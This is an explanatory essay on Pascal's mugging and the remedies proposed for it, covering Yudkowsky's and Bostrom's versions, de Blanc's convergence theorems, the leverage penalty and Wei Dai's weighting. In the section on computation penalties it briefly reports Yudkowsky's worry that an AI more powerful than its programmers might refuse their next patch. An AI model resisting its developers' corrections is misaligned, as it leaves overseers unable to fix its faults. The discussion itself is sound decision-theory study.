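# Pascal's mugging: the problem of tiny probabilities of vast utilities, and the remedies proposed for it

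## What is Pascal's mugging, and why is it a problem for expected utility?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. A stranger promises an enormous benefit or threatens an enormous harm, offers no evidence, and asks for a small payment. The stranger's story is almost certainly false, but when an agent multiplies the tiny probability that it is true by the size of the stakes, the result can be far larger than the payment. The standard theory of rational choice then seems to require paying. The problem first appeared in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal’s Mugging* (2007), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, and reached academic philosophy through Nick Bostrom's *Pascal’s mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*. Most people who hear the story are sure they should keep their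 money, but find it much harder to say which part of the theory is wrong.

### Expected utility and the complexity penalty

Under expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much the agent values it) by its probability and adds the results. Hájek and Jackson give an example in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. A bet on a fair coin pays $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. For someone who values every dollar equally, the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining it has an expected utility of 0, so the rational choice is to bet.

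Unlike a coin toss, a claim about magic powers has no obvious probability, so the agent needs a rule for setting its priors, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it considers the evidence at hand. One influential rule, Solomonoff induction, favours simple hypotheses. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given description. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, suggests picturing the prior roughly as the probability that a universal computer fed random bits will produce a given output. Twenty random bits match a particular 20-bit program with probability 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify therefore starts with a prior of about one in a million, and each further bit halves it, a reduction known as the complexity penalty.

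Ordinary evidence can overcome a prior of one in a million. To reach even odds, the agent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million to one, meaning evidence a million times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Pascal's Muggle* that anyone who tosses a coin twenty times and writes down the result has evidence that strong, and rightly believes in a sequence that had odds of about a million to one against it beforehand.

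Theorists commonly study agents that take their priors from this rule and maximise expected utility. The best-known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter 2025) gives a general form of AIXI, in which the agent weights each possible environment by 2^−K, where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. No physical machine could be AIXI, since no algorithm computes the Solomonoff prior. As Neth notes, a real system could only approximate the prior, which also depends on the programming language used to measure program length, but neither point helps much against the mugger.

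### Five dollars or 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

In Yudkowsky's 2007 post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. He is claiming that our universe is a computer program, like the simulated world in the film *The Matrix*, and that he has access to the machine running it.

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. One arrow is an ordinary power, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

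- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), which is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it.
- 3↑↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3).

The known universe has about 10^80 atoms, far too few to write out even the third of these numbers in ordinary digits. Yet a very short program can compute any of them, given enough time and memory. Each new arrow just adds a loop that repeats the previous operation, which lengthens the program by a few symbols but makes the number vastly larger.

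The complexity penalty is too small to offset such large stakes. Yudkowsky concedes that "magic powers" is a more complicated hypothesis than the English phrase suggests, since a full description would have to cover the outer world, its computers and the stranger's connection to them. Even if that description took a billion bits, a very generous allowance, the prior would be one divided by a number of about 300 million digits. But 3↑↑4, which is 3 raised to the power 7,625,597,484,987, has over three and a half trillion digits. A threat against 3↑↑4 people would therefore already far outweigh the penalty, and for a threat against 3↑↑↑↑3 people the billion bits would make no visible difference.

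Readers immediately objected. One asked why the listener couldn't make up a probability of 1/3↑↑↑↑3 if the stranger could make up the number 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that an agent has to calculate its probabilities, and that a calculation from Kolmogorov complexity gives a far larger probability than that. The problem doesn't depend on trusting the stranger. A universe with a vast population can have a short description, so its prior probability is already much too large relative to the number of lives in it. Even slight evidence linking the five dollars to those lives then determines which choice has the higher expected utility.

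Others appealed to symmetry, arguing that the stranger might just as well kill the people *because* the victim paid. This is a better objection, but it works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly. Even a difference in probability of 2 to the minus googolplex (a googolplex is 10^(10^100)), multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, leaves a number that is for all practical purposes 3↑↑↑↑3. An agent that actually computed both probabilities would have no reason to find them equal to that precision. If the difference happened to favour refusing, the agent would keep its five dollars, but for an equally absurd reason.

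Yudkowsky posed the question about an AI because people do not reason this way in practice. A person dismisses the stranger and acts on the likely explanation, that somebody wants five dollars. Yudkowsky imagined an AI built on "some bounded analogue of Solomonoff induction" that always calculates the probabilities. It would have no separate way to reject an absurd result, and in its calculations the fate of the actual Earth would be negligible beside a minute chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths. The human judgment was also hard to justify. If Yudkowsky was confident that the answer from Solomonoff induction was wrong, he was comparing it with some other standard, which he could not identify. He asked whether the mistake might be his own.

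Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses for the running time and memory they need as well as for the length of their programs, but he disliked this repair. Simulating 3↑↑↑↑3 people would take an enormous amount of computation, so the penalty would make the threat improbable enough to block the mugger. But simulating galaxies also takes a lot of computation. By the same rule, an astronomer should suspect that they are points of light on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less. Yudkowsky could see no reason to think that hypotheses needing more computation are less probable.

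### The difference from Pascal's wager

The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for belief in God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out a version in which salvation has infinite utility and every other outcome has finite utility. If God exists with probability p > 0, wagering for God has expected utility (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f) = ∞, where f is the finite utility of wagering for God if God does not exist. Wagering against God has only finite expected utility, so wagering for God has the higher expected utility however small p is.

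Much of the criticism of Pascal's wager concerns its infinite reward. The usual axioms of expected utility theory exclude infinite utilities. They also erase distinctions that ought to matter. Half of ∞ is ∞, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God has the same expected utility as simply wagering for God. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry extends this to going out for a hamburger, which has the same expected utility because there is some chance that the diner will end up a believer anyway. Many other gods are also possible, each of whom could offer an infinite reward. Yudkowsky thought this objection defeated the original wager, because infinities "are all the same size" and one can easily argue that they cancel.

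Every outcome in Pascal's mugging has a finite utility. Halving the probability of a payoff therefore halves its expected utility, and tossing a coin to decide whether to pay is worse than paying outright if paying is worth anything. The argument requires only that utility be unbounded, meaning that there is no finite limit on how good or how bad an outcome can be. Hájek and Jackson observe that unbounded utility is consistent with the continuity axiom, which infinite utilities violate. Rejecting Pascal's wager because it involves infinite utilities therefore gives no reason to reject the mugging.

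### Bostrom's dialogue

In Bostrom's version, the mugger makes an offer instead of a threat. He stops Pascal in an alley but has forgotten his gun, so he offers to repay double the contents of Pascal's wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses this offer and then one of ten times the contents, though he admits to a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger keeps his promises. The mugger then raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly replies that a larger promise is less likely to be kept. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks the man is much less likely to turn up with 20,000 livres than with 100.

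The mugger gets round this by changing the subject to magic. He says that he is an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" and can grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the chance of such powers at one in a quadrillion (10^15). For the combined claim, that the mugger has the powers and will use them to honour any promise, however extravagant, he gives one in 10 quadrillion. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the two agree to call that 1 util. An offer of 10 quadrillion happy days would have an expected value of exactly 1 util and would just cover the cost. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

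(1 / 10^16) × 10^18 − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 utils.

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics. He mentions his doubts about infinite values, hears that the mugger's powers are "strictly finite", and hands over the wallet.

The mugger first checks what Pascal believes. Pascal maximises expected utility, and his utility function is unbounded and aggregative. It adds up happy days, so 2,000 days are exactly twice as good as 1,000. He rejects risk aversion, which would make him prefer a safe option to a gamble of equal expected value, and temporal discounting, which would make later days count for less. The mugger needs the utility function to be unbounded. Bostrom has him remark that he does not strictly need Pascal to reject risk aversion and discounting, though it makes things easier. This seems right, because he can promise any finite amount of *utility* and so can raise his offer to a victim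 who discounts later days.

The mugger also needs Pascal to name a probability before hearing the offer. Once Pascal has put the chance of the mugger keeping any promise at all at one in 10 quadrillion, the mugger can choose a promise large enough to make up for it. If Pascal's credence had kept falling in proportion to the offer, as it roughly did while they were talking about livres, no offer would have been large enough. Robin Hanson responded to the 2007 post by proposing a penalty on claims of large influence, which is meant to have that effect.

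In *Pascal's Muggle* Yudkowsky complained that Bostrom's numbers are too small to pose the problem. A thousand quadrillion is only 10^18, and he was willing to assign a probability below 1 in 10^18 to the claim that a random person is what the mugger says he is. In Yudkowsky's own example, the mugger offers to save a googol lives (10^100). The expected gain is small if the mugger's hypothesis has a complexity of more than 332 bits, since 2^−332 is about 10^−100, and a hypothesis about beings who run our universe plausibly needs more than that. If the offer is a googolplex lives, the hypothesis would need a complexity on the order of a googol bits to keep the expected gain small, and a googol is vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A penalty that is exponential in complexity therefore fails only when the stakes involve at least two stacked exponentiations.

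The complaint fairly reflects Yudkowsky's original purpose, but it does not rescue Bostrom's Pascal from the mugger. Bostrom's dialogue never mentions Kolmogorov complexity. Its Pascal just reports his credences, and if he had reported smaller ones, the mugger would have named a bigger number. A reader could wrongly conclude from the dialogue that the remedy is to be more sceptical of strangers. When the stakes are as large as 3↑↑↑↑3, the complexity penalty cannot justify enough scepticism to offset them.

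### Sums that never settle

The problem arises even without a mugger. Hájek and Jackson ask the reader to pick a random person from the crowd in a stadium. There is some tiny probability that this person too would repay the gift of a wallet with an astronomical number of happy days, so the same reasoning favors handing over the wallet unasked. There is also some probability that the person would respond with astronomical misery. An agent that takes all such possibilities seriously must add up a very large number of terms, and it is not clear that the sum has a value.

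An infinite sum converges if its running total approaches a finite value, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … approaches 1. A Solomonoff reasoner predicts its next observation by adding up the weighted predictions of infinitely many hypotheses. This sum converges because each prediction is a probability between 0 and 1 and the weights shrink quickly. Utilities have no such cap, so a sum of expected utilities may not converge. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky describes how improbable scenarios in which a trivial act affects 3↑↑4 people dominate the calculation, but even less probable ones with 3↑↑5 people dominate those, and so on without end.

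*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, a note posted online, gives a short derivation of the problem. It uses a program that first reproduces everything the agent has observed so far, copied in as raw data, and then simulates m↑↑↑m long and happy lives. The program's length is a huge constant, C bits, plus about log₂ m bits to specify m, so its prior is about 2^−C/m. If utility is linear in the number of happy lives, the program contributes a fixed constant times (m↑↑↑m)/m to the expected utility. There is one such program for every m, all of them fit the evidence perfectly, and their contributions grow without limit as m increases.

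Peter de Blanc had proved a more general result in the year of Yudkowsky's post; he was one of three people with whom Yudkowsky had talked over a variant of the problem in the summer of 2006. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc models the environment as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent supplies an input, which stands for an action, and receives an output. It has tried finitely many inputs so far. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

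- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its data.
- Some positive computable function sets a floor under those probabilities. Given the number of a program in a standard list of all programs, one can compute a positive value that the probability of the corresponding hypothesis does not fall below. The prior itself need not be computable.
- The utility function is unbounded and computable. (In fact it is enough that its absolute value stays above some unbounded computable function.)

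Under these conditions the expected utility of every untried input is undefined, because the series does not converge. A bounded utility function always gives a convergent series, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The proof compares two rates of growth. Let k be an untried input, and let B(j) be the largest output on k from any program numbered up to j, ignoring programs that never halt. Like the "busy beaver" numbers of computability theory, B outgrows every computable function, in the sense that it exceeds each of them infinitely often. If some computable function F were greater than B everywhere, a program could look up its own number p in the list and output F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), which is a contradiction.

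The program responsible for B(j) can be used to build a hypothesis. On the inputs already tried, the hypothesis repeats the known data. On any other input, it searches for an output whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value and returns it. The hypothesis fits the evidence, so it has a positive probability, and the assumed floor keeps that probability from shrinking faster than some computable rate as j grows. B(j) exceeds every computable function of j for infinitely many j, so infinitely many hypotheses have a probability times utility of at least 1 in absolute value. A series with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

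The theorem depends on both assumptions about the prior. *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a 2011 thread on the forum LessWrong, began with an attempt to refute it by choosing hypotheses whose probabilities are 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, and whose utilities never exceed 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that expected utility is at most 3. This fails as a counterexample because the theorem requires the agent to include every computable function that fits the data, however contrived. A commenter in the thread still warned against overselling the theorem, because it assumes that the prior has a computable floor. Dividing each hypothesis's prior by the utility it predicts makes the expected utility sum converge easily, but no algorithm can compute a floor for such a prior, since working out the predicted utility means running a program that may never halt. De Blanc's theorem therefore covers priors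 that depend on complexity alone and leaves open the case of priors that fall as the stakes rise.

His second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), moves from a single input to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, as AIXI does, and evaluates whole policies. If the utility function has no upper bound, the expected utility of any policy is either undefined or +∞. If it has no lower bound, the expected utility is undefined or −∞, and if it has neither, the expected utility is undefined. These results require that a computation can detect the unboundedness, which is a slightly weaker condition than requiring the utility function to be computable. Past observations do not solve the problem, because a hypothesis that predicted all of them with certainty is at least as probable after them as before. This is worse than losing five dollars to the mugger, because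 an agent whose policies all have undefined expected utility cannot compare paying with refusing, or with anything else.

De Blanc lists four possible ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The first is to drop the 2009 proof's assumption that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions. He calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, because it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends and not about the family and friends themselves. Without it the theorem no longer applies, but convergence still isn't guaranteed. The second is to use an uncomputable utility function. An agent that valued each stream of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity would have unbounded utility and finite expectations, but it is hard to see why anyone would want such an agent. The third is to use a smaller set of hypotheses, so that some computable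 environments get zero probability. The fourth, which he suggests may be the simplest, is to use a bounded utility function, which guarantees convergence. Wyeth and Hutter's recent version of AIXI in effect does this. They require the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that the effect of events on utility approaches zero as they get further into the future, and every continuous function on the histories they consider is bounded.

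According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), some theorists keep unbounded utilities and look for systematic ways to rank prospects that have no numerical expected value.

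## Can the mugger's claim be given a low enough probability?

Some defenders of unbounded utility argue that the mugger's story deserves a far smaller probability than the complexity penalty gives it. For this to work, the probability must fall at least as fast as the stakes rise. If raising the stakes a thousandfold cuts the probability only a hundredfold, the mugger can win by naming a larger number. These defenders also need to justify the fall on grounds other than wanting to avoid paying the mugger.

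### Do the possibilities cancel?

One reply is to leave the probability of the threat unchanged but balance it against an equal probability of the opposite outcome. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Pascal’s Mugging*, Tom McCabe observed that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP could conceivably cause enormous suffering in some world outside ours. Nobody avoids typing them, because typing them could just as easily save lives. McCabe thought that paying the mugger, too, could just as easily cause harm as prevent it.

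Other commenters answered that the mugger, unlike the keyboard, has made a statement, and that his threat is at least slight evidence that refusing is the more dangerous choice, since people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. One commenter imagined stronger evidence: a mugger who had made smaller threats before and had always been truthful. Yudkowsky did not think even the keyboard's possibilities would cancel exactly, since "typing this destroys lives" and "typing this saves lives" are different hypotheses and an agent would compute their priors separately.

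Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, revive the reply by continuing Bostrom's dialogue. Their "many muggers" argument is modelled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. A second visitor might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for turning the first one down. The mugger has drawn Pascal's attention to remote rewards for paying, but they argue that for each of these, refusing might bring an equally probable and equally valuable reward, so Pascal can ignore both sets. They add that the request itself is evidence against the mugger's claim, because a being with such powers is less likely than an ordinary swindler to bother with a wallet.

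The point about the wallet lowers the probability that the mugger has powers, but it doesn't settle whether a mugger who did have them would favour people who pay. Hiller and Hasan's main argument is that Pascal has no reason to rank one set of these possibilities above the other. They allow that some may objectively be likelier than others, and that he should perhaps pay if the two totals differ. Their argument fairly describes a person in an alley, but it doesn't help an agent that calculates its priors, since nothing in the calculation makes the two totals equal.

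### Penalties on computation and on harm

If the possibilities do not cancel, the threat itself has to become less probable. In his post, Yudkowsky considered a penalty on computation that would achieve this. If the penalty divides each hypothesis's prior by its program's running time, the prior shrinks at least as fast as the number of simulated people grows, so the expected loss stops growing.

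Yudkowsky called this "a hack that solves the problem" and asked whether it was true. Besides the example of galaxies on a painted backdrop, he pointed out that a rough simulation of one person's mind takes exponentially less computation than real quantum physics, so the penalty would push that person towards believing that only the simulation exists. When a commenter replied that every design needs a hack somewhere, Yudkowsky said he wanted code that was elegant and made sense. He thought that programmers who patch each problem as they think of it will fail once the AI is more powerful than they are and refuses the next patch.

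Another commenter suggested treating a threat as less probable the more harm it involves. This person would worry about a threat to kill one person unless they paid $5,000, would worry roughly a tenth as much if the threat were against 1,000 people, and would ignore a threat against a million. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the physicists who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could not skip the calculation by assuming that such a deadly event was improbable, because the laws of physics do not depend on how bad an outcome is. The commenter's rule works for ordinary criminals because few of them can carry out large threats, but that is no reason to think that harmful events in general are improbable.

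### Naming the odds before hearing the offer

In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger wins after Pascal gives one in 10 quadrillion as the probability that he will keep any promise, however extravagant. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009), a reply in the same issue of *Analysis*, compares games in which one player has to go first. In the simplest, each player names a number, and the second player wins by naming the higher one. In another, the first player names n, and the second names m and wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, since the second player wins whenever m is greater than n, and few people would agree to go first. Bostrom's Pascal goes first with n = 10^16, and the mugger answers with m = 10^18.

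Baumann thinks that Pascal's probability should depend on the size of the promise, so Pascal can't give a single figure in advance. According to the online essay *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging*, Baumann calls a probability that is independent of the offer "extremely implausible" without further justification. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on LessWrong, objects that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any reward. Pascal can reasonably doubt that a man in an alley has 20,000 livres, but if the man has magic powers, a large reward may be no harder for him to deliver than a small one.

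Baumann's reply commits Pascal to certainty that the mugger lacks the unlimited powers he claims. Pascal's probability that the mugger will deliver a particular amount must be at least as high as his probability that the mugger will deliver whatever finite amount he promises. If the probability for a particular amount falls towards zero as the amount grows, the probability that the mugger will deliver whatever he promises must be exactly zero.

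Hiller and Hasan let their Pascal try Baumann's approach. He refuses to name a single figure and instead gives a formula. The probability that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss is 1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)), so no offer is worth even a millionth of a day. Pascal also guesses that the mugger will offer x days with probability 1/2^x. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who guarantees that whenever he offers x days, 2^x colleagues will silently offer the same. The contribution of each x to the expected utility is now

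2^x × (1/2^x) × x / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)) = x / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

As x grows, this approaches one millionth instead of zero, so the sum over all x is infinite. It remains infinite even if Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the Boss is so implausible. Pascal can make the sum finite again by replacing x with 2^x in his formula, but he admits to the mugger that he has no independent reason to prefer the new formula.

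The first formula failed because it depended on the size of one promise, while the Boss multiplied the number of promises. A probability that fell in proportion to the total at stake would have blocked this tactic. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also argues against a steeper fall. An agent whose probabilities fall faster than the reward rises might refuse to hand over $20 in one payment but agree to 2,000 payments of a penny for the same total reward. Pascal would still have to explain why his probabilities should depend on the stakes at all.

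### Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment

One possible explanation comes from ordinary statistics. *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), which Holden Karnofsky wrote for the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, starts by comparing two restaurants. One with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a better bet than one with three reviews averaging 5. To handle such cases, the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate includes ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, then 3.66, in every beer's score. The same rule would give the first restaurant about 4.70 stars and the second about 3.97.

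Karnofsky treats a claim about the effects of an action in the same way. Experience supplies a prior over how much good actions do, here a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone then estimates that paying the mugger is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X as well. Bayes's rule averages the prior mean and the estimate, weighting each by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

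(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1).

The adjusted value is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. An extravagant claim on thin evidence therefore counts for less than a modest one. Someone who only says that the mugger is 99.99% likely to be wrong still values paying at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X increases.

The result depends on both assumptions. If the error stayed at 1 however large the estimate became, the adjusted value would be X/2 and the mugger would win. The prior must also have thin tails, meaning it gives very little probability to extreme impacts. A normal prior gives an impact of 1,000 standard deviations a probability below 1 in 10^200,000. A prior with thicker tails would also work, but the probability it gives to impacts larger than X must fall faster than roughly 1/X. Otherwise the adjusted value can keep growing,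 even with an error as large as the estimate. The complexity penalty does not produce such a prior, because short programs can generate numbers like 3↑↑↑3.

Karnofsky also allows log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the impact follows a bell curve. These are less safe, because the adjustment reduces the claim only to a fixed root of itself if the error on the logarithmic scale has a fixed size. Even the hundredth root of 3↑↑↑3 is immense.

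The adjustment is sensible for comparing charities, where experience gives some evidence of how much an action can achieve. But experience of ordinary actions cannot show how thin the tails are at 3↑↑↑3, so choosing a normal prior for the mugger's claim assumes most of what has to be proved. Karnofsky wrote that he trusted his intuitions about such cases more than the formal framework.

### Hanson's comment and the 1/X argument

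The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested a different reason in the 2007 thread. Other commenters had proposed low priors for states of the world in which many people get hurt. Hanson thought it more promising to assume a "low correlation" between such states and what a random person claims to be able to bring about. On this view, a universe may well contain a vast number of people, but their fate is unlikely to depend on the mugger. An astronomer can still believe in galaxies, since their existence gives nobody on Earth power over them.

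The proportional version comes from Yudkowsky, since Hanson's comment contains no formula. Yudkowsky first read the comment as an arbitrary penalty on people getting hurt, but saw more in it when Michael Vassar called the point "fairly trivially provable". He reasoned that if 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they cannot all have sole control over one another's existence. Among X people whose lives depend on one person's choice, only about one in X can be the person choosing. Someone who might equally well have been any of them should therefore put the chance of being that person at about 1/X. This reduction later became known as the leverage penalty.

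Suppose that the rest of the mugger's story has a probability of 10^−20 and that paying would save all X lives. The expected number of lives saved is then 10^−20 × (1/X) × X, and X cancels:

| Lives at stake (X) | Expected lives saved without the penalty | Expected lives saved with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^−14 | 10^−20 |
| 10^100 | 10^80 | 10^−20 |
| 3↑↑↑↑3 | about 3↑↑↑↑3 | 10^−20 |

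If five dollars spent elsewhere would save a thousandth of a life, refusing is better by a factor of 10^17, and the mugger cannot change this by naming a larger number. The penalty also helps with the sums that do not converge. When utility is proportional to the number of lives, each hypothesis contributes at most its complexity prior, and those priors have a finite sum. Yudkowsky thought the penalty addressed the root of the problem, but he did not consider it a complete formal answer and asked for objections.

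### Pigs, giant minds and powerless victims

A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Michael replied that the mugger could threaten to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. The 1/X argument counts the people whom the listener might have been. If pigs matter morally but the listener could not have been one, the pigs raise the stakes without raising that count. Yudkowsky answered, "Congratulations, you made my brain asplode." Another participant concluded that the argument works only if the same measure determines both how much a being matters and how likely one is to be that being. A possible repair is to limit the mismatch by assuming that vast populations of people are at most N times less probable than vast populations of pigs. Most observers in vast worlds would then still be powerless people, and the expected stakes would fall to something like N.

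The mugger could also threaten a single giant mind whose death would be as bad as the deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 people. A penalty based on the number of victims would barely lower the probability of this claim, because there is only one victim. The commenter who raised this case wondered whether the listener should then expect to be a figment inside the giant mind. That would restore the penalty only if the mind contained vast numbers of such figments.

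The most direct attack was to have the mugger promise that his victims will know they are powerless. A listener without that knowledge can tell that they are not a victim, so if the mugger's story is true, they must be the person in control. Yudkowsky had tried to forestall this by considering the general kind of situation, in which some people have and use such power and most minds are on the receiving end, whatever they know. A commenter replied that Solomonoff induction assigns a probability to each detailed hypothesis separately, rather than to general kinds of situation. The mugger's literal story, informed victims included, takes far fewer than 10^50 bits to describe, so its prior is above 2^−(10^50), vastly larger than 1/3↑↑↑↑3.

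To keep the penalty, an agent would have to add a rule about which observer it should expect to be, and such rules are controversial. One commenter said the modified agent would have to accept Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, on which people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all the humans who will ever live. If trillions more were still to come, we would be unlikely to find ourselves among the first hundred billion or so. On this reasoning, our early position is evidence that humanity will end soon.

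In the thread, Bostrom mentioned a rival rule that he rejected, the Self-Indication Assumption. It makes a world more probable in proportion to the number of observers in it. The mugger's world therefore becomes X times more probable relative to an ordinary world in which he is lying, which cancels the factor of 1/X and brings back the original problem.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that the counting argument also fails if the number of people is infinite. In an endless family tree where everyone has sole control over X people in the next generation, everyone controls X others. The essay also objects to the size of the penalty. Billions or trillions of people may live in the coming centuries, so humanity would have to start out thinking that its chance of doing anything about global warming was about one in hundreds of billions or less. Evidence could then raise the estimate, but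 strong evidence brings its own difficulties.

### Wei Dai's weighting

Earlier in the thread, Wei Dai had proposed changing how much each person counts and leaving the probabilities alone. The idea came from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits into branches of unequal weight. Dai argued that people should care about their future selves in proportion to those weights, and extended this to everyone by making a person's moral weight fall with the amount of information needed to specify their universe and then locate them in it. In a universe of X people, locating a typical person takes about log₂ X bits, which reduces their weight by a factor of about X. The combined weight of everyone in a universe cannot exceed the prior of the program that generates it, however many people the program simulates.

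The arithmetic resembles that of the leverage penalty, but Dai's version does not depend on who the listener might have been. It still works when the mugger threatens informed victims, and also when the victims are pigs, if pigs receive weights on the same terms. It does not work when the mugger threatens a giant mind, unless the stakes within one mind are also limited.

Yudkowsky asked whether his value was shrinking as the universe expanded and he became harder to locate. Dai said yes, but everyone else's value was shrinking by the same factor, so no choice would be affected. Yudkowsky then asked whether he could make himself more valuable by putting a large, unmistakable arrow in orbit that pointed at him. Dai found this more serious and could reply only that the arrow would raise the value of everyone near him by almost as much. Neighbours would then have nearly equal value, but people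 near the arrow would still matter more than people far from it, which is hard to defend ethically.

Bostrom objected that two very similar people in a simple universe should each assign a probability of 1/2 to being either one, but each should have a moral weight of 1, not 1/2. Dai replied that probability and moral weight ought to agree, because people who did not yet know who they would be would want each person's interests to count in proportion to their chance of being that person. Dai was also sceptical of the proposal, but argued that the expected utilities would not converge without some discount, so the only question was which discount to use.

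## What happens to the leverage penalty when the evidence is strong?

The leverage penalty makes the mugger's claim so improbable that no evidence he could offer would make it believable. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* illustrates this difficulty with a mugger who offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The listener refuses, because the prior probability of having that much influence is about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky, and the whole street sees a giant image of him at a console with a button that he says will save everyone. The listener still refuses, because they can accept that he runs our universe but not that five dollars will save a googolplex people.

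A few days later the listener, who is a physicist, meets a colleague who has explained dark energy. Her equations are simple and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. They also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people, none of whom will exist if we destroy ourselves first. That would give people alive today influence over a googolplex lives, so the listener rejects the equations. This case is more damaging than the first because nobody is asking for money, and a simple theory that fits all the data is what a physicist hopes to find.

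### Why no evidence would be enough

The likelihood ratio of the torn sky is at most one divided by the chance that the listener would hallucinate it. If that chance is one in 10^20, seeing the sky tear multiplies the odds that the mugger's claim is true by at most 10^20. Yudkowsky adds that even the chance of the listener's neurons randomly rearranging themselves to produce the experience is greater than one in a googolplex.

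Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. On Yudkowsky's figures, a person receives roughly a megabit of sensory data per second, or about 3 × 10^15 bits in a century. He assumes that each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, so each can shift the odds by a factor of about a trillion at most. He puts the largest likelihood ratio anyone could encounter in a lifetime at 10^(10^26). That is far more than the roughly 10^(4 × 10^16) his assumptions imply, but both numbers are negligible beside a googolplex, 10^(10^100).

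### Paying a man who is almost certainly lying

Yudkowsky then noticed that the listener might have a reason to pay without believing the mugger. Suppose that the offer is to save 3↑↑↑3 lives, that its prior is 1/3↑↑↑3, and that the torn sky is evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion to one. The probability rises to 10^9/3↑↑↑3, and the expected number of lives saved is

(10^9 / 3↑↑↑3) × 3↑↑↑3 = 10^9.

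The answer would be the same if the mugger offered 3↑↑↑4 lives. He still gains nothing by naming a bigger number, though better evidence can help him a lot.

This is sensible behaviour, but Yudkowsky found the reasoning "a bit suspicious", because the listener hands over five dollars while still almost certain that the money will do no good. Critics have extended the objection with a side bet. After opening the sky, the mugger says that if he is telling the truth about the lives, some other surprising fact is also true, and the listener later has a chance to bet on that fact with somebody else. Most people would think the fact had become more likely and would accept good odds. A listener who applied the leverage penalty would not, because the only reason to believe the fact is a story they consider almost certainly false. The physicist has a similar problem, since the penalty might allow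 her to protect the googolplex future people, but she still could not use the equations to predict what a telescope will show tomorrow.

### Changing the prior

Yudkowsky said that if the sky really opened, he would instead pay, admit that his prior might have been wrong, and listen carefully to what the mugger said about probability. He thinks no one should assign 10^−100 to a hypothesis distinctive enough to write down in advance, see evidence of 10^10 to 1 in its favour, and calmly settle on 10^−90. Someone whose priors were any good would almost never be in that position. Anyone who is should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether the prior was a mistake.

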